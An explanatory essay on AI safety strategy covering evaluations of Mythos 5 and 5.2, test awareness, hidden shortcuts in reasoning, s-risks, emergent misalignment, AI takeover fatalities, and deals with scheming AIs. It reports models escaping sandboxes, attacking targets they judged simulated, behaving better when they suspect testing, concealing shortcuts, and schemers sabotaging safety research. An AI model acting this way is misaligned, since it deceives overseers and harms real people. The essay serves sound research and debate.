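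AISI researchers then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, but they were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

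*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was less likely to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. A sandbox is a closed-off environment meant to keep a program away from other systems.

Results like this are hard to interpret. In October, XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models were behaving better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because of awareness of being tested.

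A measurement can also improve when the model's behaviour has not. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who read only the reasoning would think the model had improved.

Even an imperfect test could be useful if a bad result led a company to hold a model back. A company might do this despite commercial pressure if the failure is visible and a replacement is only weeks away.

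### Fewer violations and the risk of catastrophe

It is an improvement if models escape their sandboxes less often, but the risk of catastrophe may not have fallen by as much. If the rate of violations fell tenfold but people gave the model 100 times as many tasks, there would be ten times as many violations as before. More capable models can also do more damage with each violation. And a catastrophe might come from a rare kind of failure that has little to do with escaping a sandbox.

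Awareness of testing adds another uncertainty. Suppose an older model breaks the rules in 40% of test scenarios. A newer one suspects a test in 95% of the scenarios and breaks the rules in 1% of those, but in 40% of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. Its overall rate is

*0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 3%*

A newer model can look far safer than an older one because its overall rate of bad behavior is low, yet still behave just as badly whenever it believes the situation is real.

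Anthropic bases its estimate of the risk from misalignment on more than a rate of misbehaviour. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm. The limitations it lists include that models may change suddenly as they grow and may be more aware of testing than the company has detected. Either could undermine several of the claims at once.

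### The hard bits

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares argued that most alignment research avoids the part of the problem likely to kill everyone. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its intended goals do. Evolution shaped humans to leave descendants, but once humans became capable enough, they invented birth control. Safeguards that worked on every weaker system could similarly fail when people need them most.

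Soares applied this objection to particular proposals. Developers might train an AI to be truthful and then ask whether it is plotting against them. But they would have to keep it truthful as its abilities grew, which is as hard as keeping it pointed at any other goal. Or they might train a second system to translate the first one's thoughts. The translator could fail when the first system invented its own concepts, and a translator capable enough to understand them would also need to be aligned.

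On this view, we can learn very little from the recent improvement in models' behaviour. Soares doesn't expect today's systems to give much more warning than they already have. If his view and Karnofsky's both imply that models in 2026 will mostly behave well, good behaviour isn't evidence for one over the other.

The most direct reply is that Soares may be wrong about the sudden change. Karnofsky thought it plausible that AI would quickly outgrow its supervisors, but saw no reason to put the chance above 50%. A participant in a later online discussion similarly wrote that pessimists' arguments in general are frightening but well short of certain, and that few people who take the difficulty seriously work on aligning the kind of AI that companies are actually building. Another participant answered that if only a long pause would be enough, people might as well aim for one.

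Even then, partial measures might help the world get through the pause. In the earlier example, a delay had an 80% chance (*s*) of passing without disaster and raised the chance of success to 50%, for a 40% chance of a good outcome. If better safeguards on existing AI raised *s* to 90%, the chance of a good outcome would be 45%. These safeguards would only have to work on existing systems, so Soares's objection wouldn't apply to them.

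Soares does not oppose all such work either. He fully supports research into models' internal workings, though he suspects it will also make AI more capable. He objects to how the field divides its effort. If 200 people were pursuing 100 largely unrelated approaches to the central problem, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even if he doubted each approach. This reasoning relies on the approaches being independent of one another, which is also what makes layered safeguards work.

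### Reassuring the wrong people

Partial success could also persuade companies and governments that the problem is under control. Bensinger objected to describing image classifiers and game-playing programs as "aligned", because making those systems reliable has little to do with making AGI safe. He compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a related problem called the "dangerous valley". Suppose a company will release a model only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 5%, a threshold it accepts because it would keep most of the profit but bear only part of the loss. It would not release a model with a 10% risk. If safety researchers reduce the risk to 4%, the company releases the model and exposes the public to a danger it would otherwise have avoided. The work does good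 only if it continues until the risk is low enough for society, or if somebody would have released the 10% model anyway.

The valley is a danger only where a poor test result would have stopped the release. In those cases, the effect on safety of getting a model past the tests also depends on whether its developers have removed the danger or only its signs.

Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, clear statements about whether a safety method will keep working on more capable systems, and a way to withdraw a model if new problems appear. Regulators could also block releases that are riskier than society is willing to accept. Outside checks are still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR relied entirely on Anthropic's August risk report when reviewing its misalignment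 section, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Safety work can alarm people as well as reassure them. Tests revealed the break-ins that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk. Without those tests, the public would have known less about the danger, and companies could more easily have denied it.

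### Speeding up AI

Safety research can also bring dangerous AI closer. Guest and colleagues point out that the same methods often make a model both safer and more useful. Training on human ratings, for example, made GPT-4 more helpful, which could bring in more money for the next model. More useful AI can also speed up AI research directly. Some discoveries from safety research help developers make models more capable. One team that increased how much text a model could process credited earlier research into models' internal workings.

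The harm depends on how much time is lost. Suppose researchers have three years left and *a*, at 2%, is proportional to the time available. A project that raises *a* by a tenth adds 0.2 percentage points. If the project also brings the deadline forward by four months, the lost time subtracts about 0.22 points, so the project does slightly more harm than good. The break-even point is about three and a half months. Very few projects could change the deadline by that much, since thousands of people are already trying to make AI more capable. A method that turned an unreliable system into a profitable product might.

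Some safety funding may also pay for ordinary AI development. Soares complained that some newcomers end up doing capabilities research with only "a thin veneer" of alignment. Guest and colleagues propose asking applicants to explain exactly how a project reduces risk, then having critics look for faults in the explanation. They also suggest sharing some dangerous findings only with people who work on safeguards, though this makes the findings harder for others to check.

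Guest and colleagues still think alignment work can do a lot of good if funders take these precautions. They would prioritize work that lowers large risks much more than it raises a product's value, because companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. Their examples include research on keeping models from seeking unnecessary power and deliberately producing small-scale alignment failures to study. Someone who expects to run out of time has even more reason to choose such projects, because they have less time to lose.

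## Making failure less harmful

The approaches described so far are all meant to raise *p*, the overall chance of success. People can also try to make failure less harmful. This work helps only if failure occurs, so its value depends on 1 − *p*, the chance of failure. In the earlier starting case, *p* was 5.8%, so the work would matter about 94% of the time.

Let *G* be how much better success is than an average failure, and let *M* be how much a project would improve the average failure. The project is worth *(1 − p)·M*. On the logistic success curve, work that adds a small step *dL* to the log-odds of success is worth *p(1 − p)·dL·G*. The project is therefore the better choice if

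*M > p·dL·G*

Suppose success is 100 points better than failure and *dL* is 0.1. Someone who puts *p* at 50% should choose the project only if it improves the average failure by more than 5 points. For someone at 5.8%, the threshold is 0.58 points. However, *M* is zero unless some failures are worse than others and people can act now to affect which one happens.

### How failures differ

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) researches s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that people could survive in a bad world, and that futures without people could contain very different amounts of suffering. It says discussions of the future tend to leave out these possibilities and consider only extinction and utopia.

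Most people would probably rank survival without control above extinction, provided the survivors had tolerable lives, and vast suffering far below both. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that risks of such suffering, or s-risks, are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. S-risks would matter even at a much lower probability, which may seem more plausible to someone who expects AI to cause extinction.

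In an earlier example, a good future was worth 100, a tolerable one 30 and extinction 0. Suppose vast suffering is worth −1,000, and that failure leads to extinction 60% of the time, tolerable survival 39% and vast suffering 1%. If *p* is 5.8%, replacing half of that 1% with extinction would add 4.7 points to the expected value of the future, while raising *p* by one percentage point would add only about 1 point. But if vast suffering were worth −10, halving its chance in the same way would add less than 0.05 points. How much priority this work deserves therefore depends heavily on a moral judgement about how bad the worst outcomes are.

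It is harder to establish whether anyone can affect these outcomes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* accepts that the long-term effects of present actions are very hard to predict. It suggests looking for factors in the near future that could lock in a lasting state of affairs, and making future people better able to prevent s-risks.

### Fail-safe measures

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) argued that avoiding the worst futures, those with vast suffering, might be much easier than reaching the best one, because it only requires ruling out certain outcomes. To reach a utopia, the right group has to build the most powerful AI, know which values to give it, and instill them without some unforeseen fault. Gloor used "fail-safe" for measures that would make an AI cause less suffering if people lost control of it.

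Even an AI with no interest in people might cause suffering as a side effect. It might create robot workers or programs that can suffer, simulate the evolution of intelligent life to learn what aliens are like, or fight other AIs. Nobody knows whether such programs would feel anything.

Gloor suggested that an AI with modest goals could be worse in this respect than one with unlimited goals. An AI with the goal of maximizing paperclips makes fewer of them whenever it uses resources on a simulation. An AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip has little else to do with its resources, so it could run enormous numbers of simulations to look for threats. Gloor was therefore especially worried about systems that might seize control just to protect their own reward signal.

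One fail-safe measure would be a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. The checks might sometimes replace a good goal by mistake. If this happened in 5% of successful cases, the chance of success would fall by 4 percentage points for someone who puts *p* at 80%, but by only 0.3 points for someone who puts it at 5.8%. A pessimist can therefore accept a much less reliable backup.

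Gloor also proposed that researchers test early systems with harmless "dummy" goals, which would lead to a decent outcome if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent. The proposal suits an AI with a short, explicit goal better than today's models, whose goals emerge from training on text and rewards. A backup goal has a similar weakness, because if developers can't reliably give an AI any goal, they can't reliably give it a backup goal either.

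*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which builds on Gloor's proposal, describes the research so far as mostly theoretical. Gloor thought people with almost any moral view could accept fail-safe measures, and that developers who already took the risks seriously would be most willing to use them. Careless developers would be harder to persuade, and pessimists often expect one of them to build the dangerous system.

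### When almost succeeding is worse

An AI that is nearly aligned could cause more suffering than one that is indifferent to people. Brian Tomasik discusses such "near misses" on the website Reducing Suffering. His simplest example is an AI that has a perfect description of what humans value but, because of a flipped sign, tries to minimise it. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. In a slightly more plausible case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it gets the design slightly wrong and creates minds with severe mental illness.

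Small errors sometimes reverse a message's meaning, which can do more harm than making it unreadable. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a fraudulent email "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

The risk of a near miss is greatest somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment research. With no research, there would be almost no near misses because nobody would be aiming at human values, and with perfect research there would be none. The table uses invented figures, in which an aligned AI causes no suffering, an indifferent one causes 1 unit and a near miss causes 20.

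| Progress in alignment | Aligned | Near miss | Indifferent | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| A little | 2% | 1% | 97% | 1.17 |
| Some | 10% | 5% | 85% | 1.85 |
| A lot | 60% | 5% | 35% | 1.35 |
| Nearly complete | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.24 |

For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, the first steps in this table increase expected suffering if a near miss causes more than three times as much suffering as an indifferent AI, because they produce one near miss for every two aligned AIs. Someone who expects alignment to stall early has the most reason to worry about this. Someone who also values happy lives might still welcome the research, because it raises the chance of a good future from zero to 10%.

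Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. A nearly aligned AI might have learned enough human values to avoid the most extreme agony, while an indifferent one would have no reason to avoid simulating it. A nearly aligned AI might also misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and so create fewer minds that can suffer. If near misses in the table were only twice as bad as indifference, every row would have less expected suffering than the one above it.

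Even someone who accepts the larger figure has better options than opposing alignment research. They can support research on near misses, such as checks by independent teams and designs in which a small error couldn't cause a disaster. Gloor recommended solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress is less likely to cause them.

Complete technical success would not rule out vast suffering either. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI with society's present values could make their flaws permanent. For example, people who care little about the suffering of animals or digital minds might build an AI that also gives it little weight. The table's assumption that aligned AI causes no suffering is therefore too optimistic.

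### What researchers can test now

The best evidence that people can influence how AI fails comes from experiments on existing models. Researchers found that training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it act maliciously in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original paper and helped show that examples of cheating to gain reward can have the same effect. The Center is especially worried about malicious personas because an AI that wants to hurt people could cause far more suffering than an indifferent one.

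CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, a partial remedy in which developers tell the model during training to behave in the unwanted way, so that it links the behaviour to the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. Anthropic found that the method prevented cheating for reward and the wider misalignment that came with it. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a system that understood its training and had reasons to resist that training.

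In other unpublished research, CLR examines whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. The group also studies bargaining between powerful AIs, because threats and wars between them could cause enormous suffering. It wants AI companies to encourage "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how two sides bargain that leave neither worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise. For example, two AIs might agree in advance to settle a failed negotiation with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would.

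CLR is drafting proposals on this for AI companies and plans to turn them into specific requests in 2026. It also studies when promoting such agreements might backfire. It planned to add one to three experimental researchers and one person to work out when intervening would be safe. The group is small, and in 2025 its executive director stepped down in January and its research director left in August. It was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget.

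### Whether an AI would spare people

How much anyone can do for people after an AI takeover depends partly on whether the AI leaves them alive. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. It could use living things for energy, and if it surrounded the Sun to collect sunlight, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever to prevent this.

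An AI may not leave the Earth alone even if it easily could. Some optimists argue that it easily could because space is so large, and Yudkowsky (2024) calculated in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that letting Earth keep its sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and he wouldn't necessarily give a stranger that much just because he could easily afford to.

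Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that people could pay for their sunlight by trading with the AI. Comparative advantage lets two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but the principle assumes both will continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, many horses could no longer earn the cost of their hay, and their owners sent them to slaughter.

Christiano agreed that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the chance at about 50% rather than 99%. He estimated that an AI would gain a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even very slight concern for people could outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wild animals and on gods they don't believe in. He thought people were more likely to die because a weak AI killed them to win a conflict,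 or because several AIs were fighting one another, than because an AI killed them for resources.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month. Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to accept that delay, either because it cared a little about people or because somebody else would reward it. If it had such a reason, there was about a 20% chance that the reason would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or competing with others.

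A commenter objected that a slight preference may not lead to even a slight sacrifice. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples may buy only peaches, and an AI that likes the Earth a little may still prefer the galaxy it would lose by waiting. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a little for people who already exist. He thought that even most people who want to maximise total happiness wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and that an AI could plausibly have a similar attitude.

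Soares accepted that an AI might care slightly about something like humans, but expected it to replace them with a version it liked better. He also said he hadn't thought much about the question, since he cared mainly about who would control the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that doesn't care at all, and he said explicitly that it addressed only the size of the solar system. So neither gives much reason to be nearly certain that an AI would lack even the slight concern Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind.

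If failure kills only half of the people now alive, an extra percentage point of *p* saves 40 million of them in expectation instead of 80 million. But Greenblatt thinks his estimates should make little difference to how hard people try to prevent a takeover, because survivors would still have lost control of their future.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a way to give an indifferent AI a reason to spare people. If humanity ever succeeds with alignment, it could run many realistic simulations of worlds where an AI has just taken over. Any simulated AI that spared its humans would receive ten real planets. An AI that took over our world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation. If it gave probability *q* to being in one, and otherwise lost one planet by sparing people, it would gain on average when

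*10q > 1 − q*

It would therefore need to think the chance was above 9%. Soares had already objected to a similar proposal, arguing that humanity might have failed in nearly every possible version of history. If success required 75 separate coin tosses to land the right way, the chance would be less than one in 10²², and the few successful worlds could offer very little. Matolcsi thought success could not be that rare, especially counting histories that diverged from ours 200 years ago. But the plan is most needed when alignment is unlikely to succeed, and it is also least convincing then, because fewer successful civilisations would exist to run the simulations.

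### Deals with early AI systems

People could also offer to pay a misaligned AI for its help before any AI is strong enough to take over. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) considers a "schemer", an AI that secretly works against its developers. An early schemer might have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting power, and its developers would soon replace it with a model that might not share its goals. It could do better by accepting payment to help people control its successors.

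The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its promises, and the AI could then spend it on anything harmless.

The main difficulty is that the AI may not believe the offer. Companies control much of what a model sees and sometimes train models on invented facts. An AI also can't sue anyone who breaks a promise, which is one reason to use a foundation.

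Let *t* be the AI's chance of taking over if it refuses, *c* its confidence that people would keep their word, and *s* the chance that people will still be in a position to pay. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, people have to offer it a share *x* of the future such that

*c·s·x > t*

With *t* at 1% and both *c* and *s* at 50%, they have to offer more than 4% of the future, or more than 20% if *s* is only 10%. An AI that expects humanity to lose control will therefore want a much larger share, unless the deal itself makes human control much more likely. Offers work better with an AI that wants little, since a small offer could satisfy it completely.

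*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that no company has the authority to promise a share of humanity's future. The period when a company needs a deal to control an AI, and the AI is still weak enough to accept one, may also be very short. The paper recommends considering deals that both sides can complete soon. For instance, a company could pay a retired model to point out past sabotage that researchers can then confirm.

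A confession alone would be less useful than evidence that others could check. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* noted that sceptics wouldn't be convinced by a confession the AI had been paid to make, and suggested paying more for checkable evidence. Deals of this kind mostly help prevent a takeover, so they raise *p* as well as making some failures less harmful.

### Hardening society

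Hardening means making the world more difficult to attack, for example by securing power grids and water supplies, keeping AI away from weapons, and requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. It works against any hostile AI, whoever built it.

If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading each of five guards, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. But as with layered safeguards, this protection is lost if the same trick works on everybody. The number of targets is also a problem. If a country had 1,000 critical sites and each independently had a 99.9% chance of resisting an attack, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one failed. Disconnecting sites from the internet isn't enough to protect them either, since Stuxnet damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection.

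Hardening is most promising against AIs that are dangerous but not overwhelmingly powerful. Greenblatt thinks failed takeover attempts could kill many people, perhaps through a pandemic, and that some measures could reduce those deaths even if another AI eventually took over. But if hardening makes a takeover more difficult without stopping it, an AI might kill more people to be sure of winning. Someone who thinks a takeover is inevitable should therefore favour defences against pandemics over defences that only prolong the fight.

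Refuges have similar limits. A sealed shelter with food and medical supplies could protect a small group from a pandemic released by an AI that people later defeated. It wouldn't protect them from an AI that had taken control and wanted to find them. If the AI wanted people alive, it could keep them alive without a shelter.

### Plan E

*Plan E for AI Doom* (2025) discusses what would still be useful if extinction were certain. It rejects hidden vaults and buried records because a superintelligence could reach them. Instead, it suggests broadcasting a description of humanity into space, since no AI could overtake a radio signal that had already left. Another civilisation that received it might learn what people valued, or even recreate humans.

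Commenters doubted that anybody would receive the message. A signal weakens as it spreads, and a narrow beam has to hit a civilisation whose location nobody knows. One commenter used chatbots to estimate that $10 million could pay to transmit about 100 gigabytes, but the chatbots' answers varied wildly. Another used a chatbot's calculation to conclude that a readable signal would need a large part of the world's electricity. Whoever received the signal might also recreate people in order to hurt them, so for someone focused on suffering, the broadcast might be worse than sending nothing.

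The rest of Plan E is more practical. Volunteers could prepare instructions for pain relief, psychological first aid and reuniting families when communications fail. Farms and zoos could plan how to spare captive animals a slow death if their keepers disappeared, and armed groups could agree in advance to stop fighting over what remained. Such plans would help in an AI catastrophe only if it lasted long enough for people to use them, but they could also be useful in an ordinary disaster even if AI went well.

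### Whether this work means surrender

*Plan E* opens by denying that it is meant to signal pessimism, and other work of this kind is also suspected of pessimism. A commenter on Soares's post said that relying on kind aliens was "giving up", because it placed hope in something that present actions hardly affect. That is a fair criticism of waiting for a merciful AI, but it applies much less to experiments on malicious personas or defences against pandemics, which people can carry out and test now.

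Discussing survivable failures could also make the public less worried about AI. Greenblatt, who gives people a fair chance of surviving a takeover, still called it "totally insane to depend on this". Hiding the possibility of survival would also be a mistake. Another commenter compared hiding it to climate campaigners frightening people into action by falsely claiming that a missed emissions target would kill everyone.

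It is easier to estimate how much prevention work would be lost. On the earlier scale, with *p* at 5.8%, a project that improved the average failure by half a point would add 0.47 points to the expected value of the future. It would do net harm if it drew away enough effort to lower *p* by about half a percentage point. A group trying to raise $400,000 is unlikely to draw that much effort from a field in which MIRI alone planned to spend $8 million in 2026. The objection would be much stronger if leading alignment researchers left to work on broadcasts, which can help only after humanity has lost.
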